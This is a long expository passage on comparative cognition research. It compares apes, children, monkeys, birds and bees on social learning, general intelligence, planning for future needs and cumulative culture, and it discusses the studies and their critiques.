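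This answers the concern about the tester well, but the apes may have been at a disadvantage before testing began. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that children grow up among people who constantly point at things and hand them over, whereas most captive apes do not. In an earlier experiment on finding food by following a pointing finger, children beat the apes on average, but the two apes in the group that people had raised did about as well as the children. Such practice would help with gestures far more than with tasks using sticks, so it could produce the same lopsided result as an evolved social skill.

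Small differences in procedure can also create a gap between species. Leavens and colleagues describe a study in which about half of the one-year-olds pointed at a toy they could not reach, while apes always walked as close as they could to food before gesturing. The toys were less than 2 metres away and the food was 6 metres away. When Leavens and others put food about as far from 166 chimpanzees as the toys had been from the children, about half of the chimpanzees signalled from where they were.

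Leavens and colleagues also object that apes take such tests in cages and children do not. In the 2007 study, however, the children and some of the apes faced the tester through the same kind of window, so a barrier probably explains little of that gap. Tomasello and Call (2008) answered similar criticisms from Christophe Boesch, who co-wrote the letter. They said nobody had shown that captive apes have fewer mental skills than wild ones, and that apes raised by people seem to have more. If so, the sanctuary apes may have scored below their potential.

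### After the age of two

The age difference is harder to dismiss. The toddlers' brains had two decades of maturing left, while many of the apes were adolescents or adults. On the raw-intelligence view, the advantage of a slowly developing brain might well appear only later, so a tie at age two and a half is weak evidence that there is no advantage.

*Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) compared 48 children with 49 chimpanzees and bonobos on 14 tasks, all between about two and four years old. The children were already ahead on the social tasks at two. On the physical tasks they were level with the apes at two, ahead at three and far ahead at four, while the apes' scores did not change significantly with age.

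The team also followed 44 young apes for three years, in case they were just developing more slowly. The apes' social scores rose by about 6 percent, whereas the children had improved by over 30 percent in both domains in two years. By the age of seven, the apes could usually work out which container a person was trying to open, which children could do at two. Even at eight, the apes as a group failed to copy a demonstrated action or to finish something a person had tried and failed to do.

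These results largely answer the objection about age, at least for the social gap. They also make it harder to attribute the differences between apes and children to the human tester. As Wobber et al. point out, unfamiliarity with humans should affect an ape as much at two as at four, so it cannot explain why children improve faster, and the tester plays little part in most physical tasks.

But the finding also weakens the original case against general intelligence. Children and apes perform equally well on the physical tests only for a short time, and by four the children lead on both the physical and social tests, as the general intelligence hypothesis predicts. Wobber et al. argue that social skills develop first and then speed up everything else. In their data, children who had mastered certain later skills had always mastered certain early social ones. The cultural hypothesis predicts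 this order, but we would also see it if a general ability to learn were growing and the social tasks happened to be easier for children. Language is a further complication, since the children's vocabularies were growing rapidly over the same two years. Wobber et al. suggest testing children who lack spoken language, and animals such as dogs that cooperate readily but cannot talk.

### Monkeys, lemurs and birds take the test

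Testing animals with much smaller brains is one way to check whether the battery measures intelligence well. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have given all or part of it to ten more primate species and four kinds of parrot.

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. These monkeys' brains are a fraction of the size of a chimpanzee's, yet they scored much like the apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at tool use and keeping track of objects in space, and not at any social task. *The lemur baseline* reports that lemurs, whose brains are smaller still, did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but matched them on the social ones. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes 37 parrots that also equalled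 chimpanzees on the social tasks and fell short on the physical ones, although the parrots often did no better than chance.

Schmitt and colleagues see two ways to interpret such results. Social skills may have changed little for tens of millions of years and then improved rapidly in the human lineage. Or the social tasks may depend so heavily on human habits that they miss real differences among other animals. The second possibility is serious, because a test on which lemurs score as well as chimpanzees is probably not measuring everything chimpanzees know about each other. The physical tasks seem somewhat better at separating species, but even on those, macaques came close to an ape with several times as many neurons. A tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on such tasks is therefore weaker evidence of similar ability than it first appears.

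Individual scores may be unreliable too. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, gave five tasks to 43 great apes every two weeks for a year and a half. Group averages were largely stable, and most of the reliable differences between individuals lasted from one session to the next. But the apes followed a person's gaze less and less, presumably because they never gained anything by it. A low score on such a task may mean that an ape has lost interest rather than that it cannot tell where someone is looking.

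### General intelligence in animals

Herrmann and colleagues asked whether one species is better than another at everything. Psychologists who study general intelligence usually compare individuals of the same species. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a statistical technique called factor analysis can summarise this tendency in a single number, *g*, for each person. *g* typically accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in people's scores.

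If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share that one factor explains is

[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

If five tests correlate with one another at only 0.25, the first factor explains 40 percent of the variation. If the tests are unrelated, it still explains 20 percent, and chance pushes the figure higher in a small sample. Six unrelated tests given to 16 animals would typically produce a first factor that explains about a third of the variation. The percentage alone is therefore poor evidence of general intelligence. It matters more whether all the tests contribute to the factor in the same direction and whether the factor predicts anything else.

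Mice provide the best evidence that other animals have something like *g*, according to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017). One factor usually explains 30 to 40 percent of the variation in how well mice learn mazes, smells and warning signals. Differences in fear or physical fitness don't fully explain this factor. Mice that scored high on it were also better at reasoning tasks, such as working out what an unfamiliar object meant by ruling out the familiar ones. Training the working memory of mice raised their scores.

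The evidence from apes is less consistent. When Herrmann's team reanalysed their data, they found two separate factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, but no general factor in either. The general factor, *g*, is very well established in humans, so its absence in the children suggests a problem with the tests or the analysis. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) then gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor. Genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it, and the results were similar when 86 of the chimpanzees took the tests again two years later.

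Some primate species may also do better than others across many abilities. Burkart and colleagues cite a study of 62 primate species that counted reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others, deception and extracting hidden food. A single factor explained 65 percent of the differences between species, and species with larger brains scored higher on it. This supports the idea that primate evolution has often raised many abilities together, although a study that tested seven species in experiments, instead of counting reports, found no such factor.

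Several critics think that Burkart and colleagues read too much into correlations. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) makes a similar point. If a parasite makes some mice sluggish, those mice will do badly on every test, so scores on different tests will be correlated even if mice have no general ability. Burkart and colleagues themselves discuss another possibility, that separate skills help one another develop and so become correlated as an animal grows up.

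Burkart and colleagues answered the commentaries in *Future directions for studying the evolution of general intelligence* (2017) by turning the disagreements into predictions that experiments can test. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, have since reported a general factor in pigeons. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes one in dogs, but only as a statistical construct until further tests show what it measures. Apes should soon be easier to study in this way, because *EVApeCognition* has made public the results of 150 studies of 81 apes in Leipzig.

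Even a well-established *g* in chimpanzees would not explain why humans differ from them. People who run fast also tend to jump far, but it doesn't follow that kangaroos and horses differ mainly in general athletic ability. The animal research does, however, undermine the claim, which Burkart and colleagues associate with Pinker, that only humans have a flexible general intelligence while other animals rely on instincts for particular problems.

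It also casts doubt on the choice Herrmann and colleagues set out to make. An animal that has watched another crack a nut still has to practise, so Burkart and colleagues argue that selection for learning from others also improves the ability to learn alone. If they are right, a species that depended more and more on culture would also gain general intelligence, and the same evolutionary change could explain both children's early social skills and their later lead with objects.

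### Tasks at which chimpanzees seemed to win

A young chimpanzee called Ayumu became famous for apparently having a better memory than people. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) had taught Ayumu the order of the numerals 1 to 9. In the hardest version of their test, five numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen, then turned into white squares, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80 percent of the trials right. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen, the students' score fell to about 40 percent while Ayumu's stayed near 80.

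Ayumu had practised far more than the students, however. This put the students at a disadvantage similar to that of the sanctuary apes, which had to interpret pointing after growing up with little of it. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that extended practice raised people's accuracy to about Ayumu's level, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) reported that practised people could do better still. The original result therefore does not show that chimpanzees have better memories than humans. But a chimpanzee can match trained people at taking in a brief display, which is evidence against the idea that human brains are superior at every mental operation.

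Chimpanzees have also done well in games where a predictable player loses. Christopher Martin, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2014) had pairs of chimpanzees choose left or right on linked touchscreens. One player won a reward if the choices matched, and the other won if they differed. Game theory predicts how often each player should choose left at the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy.

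Suppose the player who wants a match gets four pieces of apple for matching on the left but only one for matching on the right, while the opponent gets two for any mismatch. The predicted strategy for the opponent is to choose left only one time in five, because left and right then both bring the first player 0.8 pieces on average. The first player should choose left half the time, despite the larger prize there, since any other rate would let the opponent win more often.

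Over many rounds, the chimpanzees came closer to the predicted equilibrium rates than Japanese students and men from a village in Guinea did. Matsuzawa, who took part in the study, has suggested that our ancestors gave up some such skills as they gained language. But only six chimpanzees played, in three mother-offspring pairs. Playing near those rates also doesn't require much thought about the opponent, because a player may reach them by moving towards whichever side has brought more reward lately. People who look for patterns or try to outguess their rivals can end up further away. The result is therefore not good evidence that the chimpanzees reasoned better than the humans.

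### Order and shape

Neither kind of task tests whether humans gained one new ability. Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind propose that only humans accurately remember the order of stimuli that appear one after another. Ayumu's performance does not contradict this theory, because he saw all the numerals at once and had learned their order over years of training.

An animal that keeps only fading traces of stimuli could still learn to tell two orders apart, because the latest stimulus leaves the strongest trace. But it should learn slowly and make mistakes whenever the timing makes the traces similar. An animal that remembers the order itself should not have this difficulty.

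Until recently, most of the evidence came from birds, rats and monkeys. Lind and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, tried the task with bonobos, one of humans' closest relatives. After more than 2,000 trials, the bonobos had not learned to tell two colours in one order from the same colours in the reverse order, while humans succeeded almost at once. But people can silently name the colours, so their advantage may come from language rather than from a separate memory for order. To find out, researchers would have to keep people from using words during the task, or test children too young to have them.

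Another proposal is that only humans break what they see into simple, abstract parts and combine them by rules, as they do in language. Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with four-sided shapes. Participants saw six shapes on a screen and had to pick out the one with a corner in the wrong place. The other five were the same apart from their size and orientation. People found this easy when the five were squares or rectangles and much harder when they had no right angles, parallel sides or equal sides. The effect appeared in French adults and preschool children, and in Himba people in Namibia with little or no schooling, so lessons in geometry can't explain it.

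Baboons learned to pick out the odd picture in a set, but they did no better when the shapes were regular. An artificial neural network trained to recognise images predicted the baboons' mistakes quite well. To predict the humans' choices, the researchers had to add a model that described each shape by exact properties such as parallel sides and right angles. They concluded that people encode shapes as symbols and that baboons probably do not.

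A later study of crows complicates that conclusion. Philipp Schmidbauer, Andreas Nieder and colleagues (2025) trained two carrion crows to peck at the odd shape in a group, starting with easy cases such as a star among moons. When the crows were then shown four-sided shapes, they did better with regular ones without further training, as people do. Sensitivity to regular shapes is therefore not unique to humans, although crows may have it without using anything like symbols. Neither study included chimpanzees, so we cannot tell from them whether human sensitivity to regular shapes is older than our split from the other apes.

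## Experiments on planning for the future

In all of those tests, an animal that chose correctly got its reward within seconds. Planning means acting now for a need one does not yet feel, when neither instinct nor past reward already prompts the action. Much behaviour that looks far-sighted does not meet this definition. Milius, in *Bird Plans*, points out that geese may fly south in response to cues, and that a cat may come to expect a meal whenever it hears a car pull up. A cat lurking by a mouse hole is not planning either, because it is already hunting.

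According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, only humans can act on a need they do not currently feel. A person who has just had lunch can shop for the weekend, but an animal with a full stomach should be unable to provide for later hunger. Researchers treat providing for a future need as a test of imagination because an animal that could picture itself hungry tomorrow should feel some of that hunger now and act on it (Thom and Clayton, 2015, *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*).

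The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a related "spoon test", after an Estonian story about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the pudding because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal passes if it collects a tool in one place and keeps it for later use in another, with nothing nearby to prompt it. The hardest part, according to *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, is making sure the animal does not already want the reward.

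### Apes that save tools

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave apes a version of the spoon test in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They taught bonobos and orangutans to get grapes out of a container by pushing a plastic pipe into a slot. Then they blocked the container with a clear panel and let each ape choose from the pipe and several useless objects. They sent the ape to a waiting room and cleared away whatever it had left behind. An hour later they let it back in with the panel removed, and it could get the grapes if it had brought the pipe.

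Three bonobos and three orangutans had 16 attempts each and succeeded seven times on average, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. The best ape succeeded 15 times and the worst twice. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* gives a lower overall rate of about 30 percent. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reported that with a 14-hour overnight delay, the bonobo Kuno succeeded in eight of 12 attempts and the best orangutan, Dokana, in more than half. Apes also succeeded when they could not see the apparatus while choosing. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the precursors of planning evolved more than 14 million years ago, before the lineages of the living great apes separated.

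The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that the apes simply associated the tool with food. Four other apes got a reward for bringing back the right tool but had nothing to use it on. Two never brought it, and the others seldom did. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli was not persuaded. The apes in the main experiment had used the pipe in training and had no experience with the other objects, which Povinelli said "might as well be books of Shakespeare." Most of these apes also did not bring the pipe back consistently until halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were still learning.

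Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, made the task harder by having apes make the tools themselves. They gave 25 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans two soft wooden boards and eight minutes to break sticks off them before a feeding device opened. Each stick could push out one grape and was then lost. The apes prepared sticks mainly when they would need them, which counts against the idea that they were just keeping the sticks as valuable objects. But when they needed eight sticks, they made fewer than two in advance on average. Shortening the feeding time from 120 seconds to 50 did not make them prepare more.

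The number may be low partly because the sticks were easy to make. Some apes could make one in five to ten seconds, so they often got most of the grapes anyway. The apparatus also stood in the room throughout, and the apes presumably wanted the grapes from the start. The experiment therefore tests whether apes prepare for a later step in getting something, but not whether they prepare for a need they don't yet feel.

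### Breakfast for jays

Birds that store food seem to come closer to meeting that condition. In 2007 Nicola Clayton and her colleagues housed eight western scrub-jays in cages with two side rooms. On some mornings they shut a bird in one room for two hours without breakfast, and on others in the second room with food. They served only powdered food, which the birds could not store. Then, on a single evening, they offered whole pine nuts. Although the jays could eat their fill, they stored an average of about 16 items in the room without breakfast and about five in the other, according to *Time in mind*. In a second experiment, the jays had received peanuts in one room in the mornings and kibble in the other, and they stored more of each food in the room that had lacked it.

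The birds had not stored food in these rooms during training, so they could not have learned where to put it by finding it again. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth said the results "unambiguously" met the criteria for planning. But she also suggested that jays may tend to store each food where they have seldom found it. This would spread out their supplies and protect them from thieves that raid one place, without the birds having to think about the next day's breakfast.

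In *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) ran a test in which the two explanations predict opposite behaviour. Their jays visited three rooms in rotation over nine days, with food available every other day. A room might therefore have food on a bird's first and third visits but not on its second. A jay trying to even out its supplies across rooms should avoid storing food in this room, where it has usually found some. A jay that has worked out the pattern should store food there, because its next visit will fall on a day without any. The birds did neither and stored food evenly across the rooms. This is only weak evidence against planning, since a jay might plan for tomorrow and still fail to work out two overlapping cycles.

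The original result is also uncertain. It did not replicate in Canada jays, according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, suspect that six birds were too few. They built a model of a bird that remembers what it stored, where and how long ago, but cannot imagine the future. The simulated bird gradually becomes more likely to store a food where it has been hungry for that food, which is enough to produce the breakfast result.

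The model reproduced the findings of 28 experiments about as well as a rival model that looked ahead by replaying past events. But Brea and colleagues had to adjust it separately for each experiment, so matching all 28 is less impressive than it sounds. Even if the jays do plan, they evolved to store food, so their behaviour would not show that they can plan for anything else.

### Ravens, tokens and learned value

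In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested ravens on tool use and trading because ravens don't normally do either. They taught hand-raised ravens to open a box with a stone and to swap a bottle cap for food. Later they offered the useful object on a tray with three useless ones, and the birds had to keep it for 15 minutes before they could use it. Five ravens took part, four in each task.

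In the tool task the ravens chose and used the stone in 79 percent of trials. In the trading task they chose the cap 143 times out of 144 and later exchanged 78 percent of the caps they had taken. When the delay was 17 hours, they succeeded in 89 percent of tool trials and 96 percent of trading trials. When the researchers added a small treat that the birds could eat at once, the ravens still chose the useful object about 73 percent of the time, and they always chose it if they could use it immediately.

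Kabadayi and Osvath argue that a raven choosing an object only for its own value should not care how long it has to wait. They also stress that the ravens chose the useful object on all eight first trials, four in each task. The odds of doing this by chance are one in 65,536. This rules out luck and learning during the test, but not earlier learning, since the birds had already traded caps for food 35 times in training. In a critique published the same year, Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf attributed the ravens' choices to associative learning.

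Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, turned this objection into a simulation. Lind is one of the sequence theorists, who think animals remember the order of events poorly. The simulated animal has two kinds of memory. One, *v*, is the learned value of doing a particular thing in a particular situation. The other, *w*, is the learned value of the situation or object itself. After each action they change by

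Δ*v* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, such as food, and *w*′ is its learned value. Lind set the speed of learning, α, at 0.2. The second equation lets value spread backwards from food to the things that precede it. This is how clicker training works. An animal that has often heard a click before food will learn new behaviour just to hear the click.

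Suppose good food is worth 6, as in the simulation, every *w* starts at zero, and actions carry no penalty. The first time a raven trades a cap, the value of seeing the person waiting for it rises from 0 to 1.2, a fifth of the way to 6. The cap gains no value yet, because the sight of the person still had no value when the raven picked the cap up. On the second trade, picking up the cap leads to the sight of the person, now worth 1.2, so the cap's value rises to 0.24. After 35 trades, both are worth almost 6.

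The simulated raven picks each option with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*v*</sup>. The value of *v* is now also close to 6 for taking the cap, at most 2 for a small treat, and about 0.3 for each useless object after five fruitless tries. The simulated raven therefore takes the cap about 97 percent of the time, without imagining any future exchange.

Lind simulated 500 animals in each experiment and reproduced the main results. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes because they had more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless. They did best in the final experiment, by which time they had the most practice and where a correct choice was rewarded immediately. When Lind removed *w*, the simulated animals failed, because taking a cap never brings food straight away. Long delays make little difference in the model because a raven that has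 learned to value caps still values them the next day. Lind also doubts Mulcahy and Call's control, because the apes in it never used the tool to get food and so had little reason to connect the two.

The simulation fits the data poorly in one case, when ravens had to wait to trade. Real ravens took the small treat in about a quarter of these trials, while simulated ones almost never did. Lind also assumed that the animals could already carry objects and move between rooms, although taking a tool away and bringing it back an hour later was much of what Mulcahy and Call wanted to explain. The simulation shows that planning isn't necessary for most of these results, but it can't show how the animals made their choices.

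The same doubt applies to experiments in which apes save tokens to trade later. Chimpanzees had done badly in one such test, but *Great apes can defer exchange* describes a replication in which chimpanzees and orangutans succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that after so much training, the apes may have picked the token simply because it had often brought a reward.

### A control that could settle the matter

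A decisive experiment would test a choice that learned value can't guide. An ape would first learn that a hook opens a red box and a tube opens a blue one, earning equally many rewards with each. The experimenters would then show it for the first time that only the blue box will be available tomorrow, take it to another room and let it choose one tool to keep. Learned value would give it no reason to prefer the tube, but an ape that is thinking ahead should take it. To meet the other half of the definition, the ape should be too full to want the food when it chooses.

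Lind recommends testing without rewards, so animals can't learn the right answer during the test. One choice from each of ten apes could be enough. If they were guessing, nine or more would be right only about once in a hundred such experiments.

### Planning in the forest

Wild apes face problems that no experimenter has trained them to solve. Karline Janmaat and colleagues (2014) followed five female chimpanzees for 275 days and recorded when they left their sleeping nests and where they ate breakfast. Ripe figs do not last long, and other animals want them too. As Janmaat recounts in *What animals do not do or fail to find*, the chimpanzees left earlier when they ate figs for breakfast, but only if the trees were far away, so they reached distant figs at about the same time as near ones.

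The chimpanzees therefore seem to have known where they were going before they set out and to have allowed for the journey. They may well have woken up hungry, though, in which case they were acting on a need they already felt. They could also have learned when to leave for each tree from years of arriving late and finding it stripped.

Chimpanzees also collect tools before going to a particular termite nest. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* describes this as at least planning for a current need, such as hunger, which seems right.

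The newest evidence comes from *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use* (Zanutto, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2026), a study of two groups in a Congolese sanctuary. The researchers placed a log with food in its holes in the groups' forested enclosures. Of the 48 bonobos, 28 arrived at least once carrying a tool or material to make one, and they did so more often as the experiment went on. The researchers count this as planning. But the first bonobo in each group to arrive with suitable material did not make a tool from it, and learning by reward could also explain the increase over time. Still, people had not trained the bonobos to do this, and the species rarely uses tools in the wild.

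### Preparing for two outcomes

A plan may also have to allow for more than one outcome. In the forked-tube test that Redshaw and Suddendorf introduced in 2016, an experimenter drops a treat into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and a participant must cover both exits to be sure of catching it. In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) report that five of the 14 apes and monkeys they tested (three chimpanzees, an orangutan and a capuchin monkey) covered both exits at some point, but all five then went back to covering one. Children usually master the task between the ages of three and five, and four-year-olds often cover both exits from the first trial.

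Trouble coordinating two hands can't fully explain the apes' failures. In a test by Lambert and Osvath (2018), chimpanzees covered both exits in 24 percent of trials when two treats fell at once, but in only 3 percent when one treat might come out of either. Covering just one exit still catches the single treat half the time, so an animal content with half the treats has little reason to change.

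Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2023) first taught chimpanzees to steady two food platforms at once, so that difficulty using both hands would not affect the results. They then dropped a stone through a tube onto one of the platforms, where it would tip off the food unless the chimpanzee was steadying that platform. The chimpanzees steadied both platforms in 72 percent of trials when the tube was forked and the stone could hit either one, and in 49 percent when it could hit only one. On the first trial there was almost no difference. Eight of the 16 chimpanzees steadied both platforms when the stone could hit either, and seven did when it could hit only one.

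Redshaw and Suddendorf think the second exit may simply have drawn the chimpanzees' attention to the second platform, and that they may have wanted both pieces of food without understanding that the stone would hit one or the other. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, accept that the extra exit was a possible flaw, but say an earlier experiment without it also found that chimpanzees consider alternatives. They also acknowledge that in another test, where one cup certainly held a reward and another only might, chimpanzees did not behave as if they understood possibilities.

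The children's results also depend on the task. Even three-year-olds can choose a container that is certain to give them what they want over one that only might, but most children don't pass the forked-tube test until four or five. Engelmann and colleagues think the tube is harder because the child has to invent a response to an event that someone else controls. If so, the apes may also understand more than their failures suggest. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* reports that elephants tested individually did about as well as two-year-old children.

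Engelmann and colleagues propose that researchers who disagree design the next experiments together and agree in advance what each result would mean. One such collaboration, which included Clayton and Suddendorf, reported in 2020 that New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use.

### Calendars, numbers and stores

The longest delay in the ape and raven experiments was 17 hours, whereas a farmer waits months for a harvest. Some wild jays live through the winter on food they stored the season before, but they do this only with food. People can plan that far ahead for almost anything, partly by using tools they have inherited.

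Suppose a family has 600 kilograms of grain after the harvest, needs 100 for seed and eats two kilograms a day. The remaining 500 kilograms will last 250 days. If the next harvest is 300 days away, the family must cut its meals to under 1.7 kilograms a day now, while the store is full and nobody is hungry. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, animals should be unable to do this, but the family doesn't have to imagine future hunger vividly. Number words and a calendar turn the problem into a simple sum, a granary preserves the grain, and a contract can stop a neighbour from taking it. People can compare amounts without number words, but rationing a harvest that way would be much harder.

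Before they master any of this, children develop a sense of the future, at around two, and some ability to plan, by four or five. Children from three cultures prepared for both exits in the forked-tube test, at ages when few could have worked out how long a store of grain would last. Preparing for alternatives a few seconds away therefore doesn't require calendars or arithmetic. It may still depend on culture, because by four a child has spent years hearing other people talk about tomorrow and what might happen.

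A farmer's longer plans also benefit from a mature brain. Inherited tools such as calendars and granaries cannot explain how human planning began, because somebody had to care about the next season before a calendar was worth making. But once people had these tools, a person of ordinary foresight could plan a year ahead without having to invent them.

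## Experiments on copying and improving what others know

Today's farmers inherited calendars and granaries through long chains of people who copied them and occasionally improved them. People can copy in different ways. A child who finds a tied shoelace may try to make a matching bow, which psychologists call *emulation*, or copying a result. If the child watches someone's hands and repeats the movements, that is *imitation*, or copying the actions. In *teaching*, someone who has the skill helps the learner, perhaps by slowing down or saying which loop comes next.

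A finished object doesn't always show how to make it. A potter can learn most of how to make a simple pot from its shape, but someone looking at a loaf of bread can't see that the baker left the dough to rise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that in experiments, people have improved simple tools over several generations by emulation alone, which means copying the result rather than the method. For harder tasks, improvement is more likely when people can teach or talk to each other, according to a review by Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*.

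Even careful people copy inexactly. In one experiment in the review, people resized a picture of a stone handaxe to match the previous person's version, and their errors suggested that they could not see differences of less than about 3.4 percent. When people made clay figurines, the equivalent figure was 8 percent for experts and 15 percent for novices. Random errors partly cancel out, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of copies. If each copy typically differs from the one before by 3 percent, the hundredth will typically differ from the original by about 30 percent. A design will drift without improving unless people favour the better copies.

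### A puzzle box with three stages

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) gave the same puzzle box to children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys to find out what allows a group to build on its own discoveries. Sliding a door sideways revealed a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide to the best one. The chimpanzees and monkeys could get carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children could get progressively better stickers.

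Four groups of chimpanzees, totaling 33 animals, each had the box for 30 hours. One chimpanzee reached the last stage and four others reached the second. A group of about 20 capuchins had it for 53 hours, and two reached the second stage. The 35 children, aged three and four, worked in groups of four or five for two and a half hours, and 15 reached the last stage.

Dean and colleagues gave the chimpanzees another chance to learn by training one female in each of four more groups to open all three stages. These females did so about 150 times in each three-hour session, or about 1,200 times over eight sessions. Many of their companions learned to slide the door, but the solutions to the later stages did not spread.

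The children helped each other a great deal. The researchers counted 23 occasions on which one child told another what to do, as in "push that button there", and 215 on which a child gave away a sticker. No chimpanzee or capuchin ever gave away food, and chimpanzee mothers took food from their young more often than the reverse. Children also tended to repeat what they had just seen another child do, which the other animals did not. The children who got furthest had received the most help:

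| Last stage reached | Children | Taught by another child | Given a sticker | Mostly copied what they saw | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| First | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Dean and colleagues conclude that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity together. They argue that the learners' cleverness can't explain the pattern, because other children taught them and gave them stickers.

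But the pattern would partly appear even if help made no difference, because in a group where nobody has opened the box, no child has a sticker to give away or a solution to teach. Two of the eight groups barely touched the box. In one of them, a child dropped the cup for holding stickers and the whole group started a game of throwing and chasing it, which was also social learning. All the children worked in groups, so we also don't know how many would have reached the last stage alone.

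Dominance, theft and lack of interest in the food do not easily explain the difference between the species. High-ranking chimpanzees did not monopolise the box, and animals that had food stolen from them tended to do better. The chimpanzees also wanted the grapes. They poked stalks through the smell holes in the doors 29 times, always aiming for the best food in the box. But the primatologist Victoria Horner told Discover, in *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, that the results do not show that chimpanzees completely lack cumulative culture, since they can imitate and sometimes help one another.

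Chimpanzees may also see a better method and not adopt it. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way to get a token out of a box, then let them watch a companion use a quicker one. Only a few switched, but most did when the researchers made the old method much less efficient. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) found that most three- to five-year-olds switched to a more efficient method after seeing it. A species that changes its methods only when the old ones work poorly will improve them slowly, however well it can copy.

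### Learning what one could not invent

Claudio Tennie and others argue for a stricter limit, that apes never copy know-how, meaning how to do something. An ape may learn from others where the nuts are and that stones are useful, but it works out for itself how to crack them. Chimpanzee traditions would then consist entirely of things that any chimpanzee could invent in the right circumstances, which Tennie calls the species' "zone of latent solutions". He and his colleagues cite as evidence captive apes that have invented nut-cracking without seeing it done.

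Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this idea with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. To get a few peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, drop the ball into a hole and let the drawer close. The box stood in each group's enclosure for three months with about 75 balls lying around it, and no chimpanzee worked out how to use it.

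The researchers then trained one female from each group, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill. Rachel learned it after watching nine successes and then performed it 926 times. Renate never learned it, despite watching 406 successes. Chimpanzees that had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. At the low end of the team's estimate, an animal that had seen ten would learn 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none.

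In the second phase, the chimpanzees had a trained companion, but the box was also attached to the mesh of the indoor quarters and a person supplied the peanuts, which may have renewed their interest. Still, every chimpanzee that learned the skill had first watched at least nine successes, so social learning is the most likely explanation. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the actions themselves or mainly learned that the ball and the drawer mattered. The sanctuary groups also had 78 hours with a skilled companion, compared with 24 in the experiment by Dean and colleagues, which may be why the skill spread only in the sanctuary groups.

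Even bumblebees, whose brains have roughly a million neurons, can learn from others a behaviour they apparently cannot invent. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and uncover sugar water in a box. Three colonies had access to these boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one.

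This is a better test of what an individual can invent than most experiments on people. Derex and colleagues point out that laboratory experiments are far too short to show that a task is beyond what one person could achieve in a lifetime. Bumblebees in one study, however, foraged for only about eight days on average, and 22 at most, so the longest test lasted longer than a typical bee's foraging life.

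Bees ignored the blue tab until the experimenters put a second drop of sugar water under it. The experimenters later removed this drop, and training each bee took about two days. They then paired trained bees with 15 untrained ones for up to 13 hours. Five of the 15 learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for pushing the blue tab.
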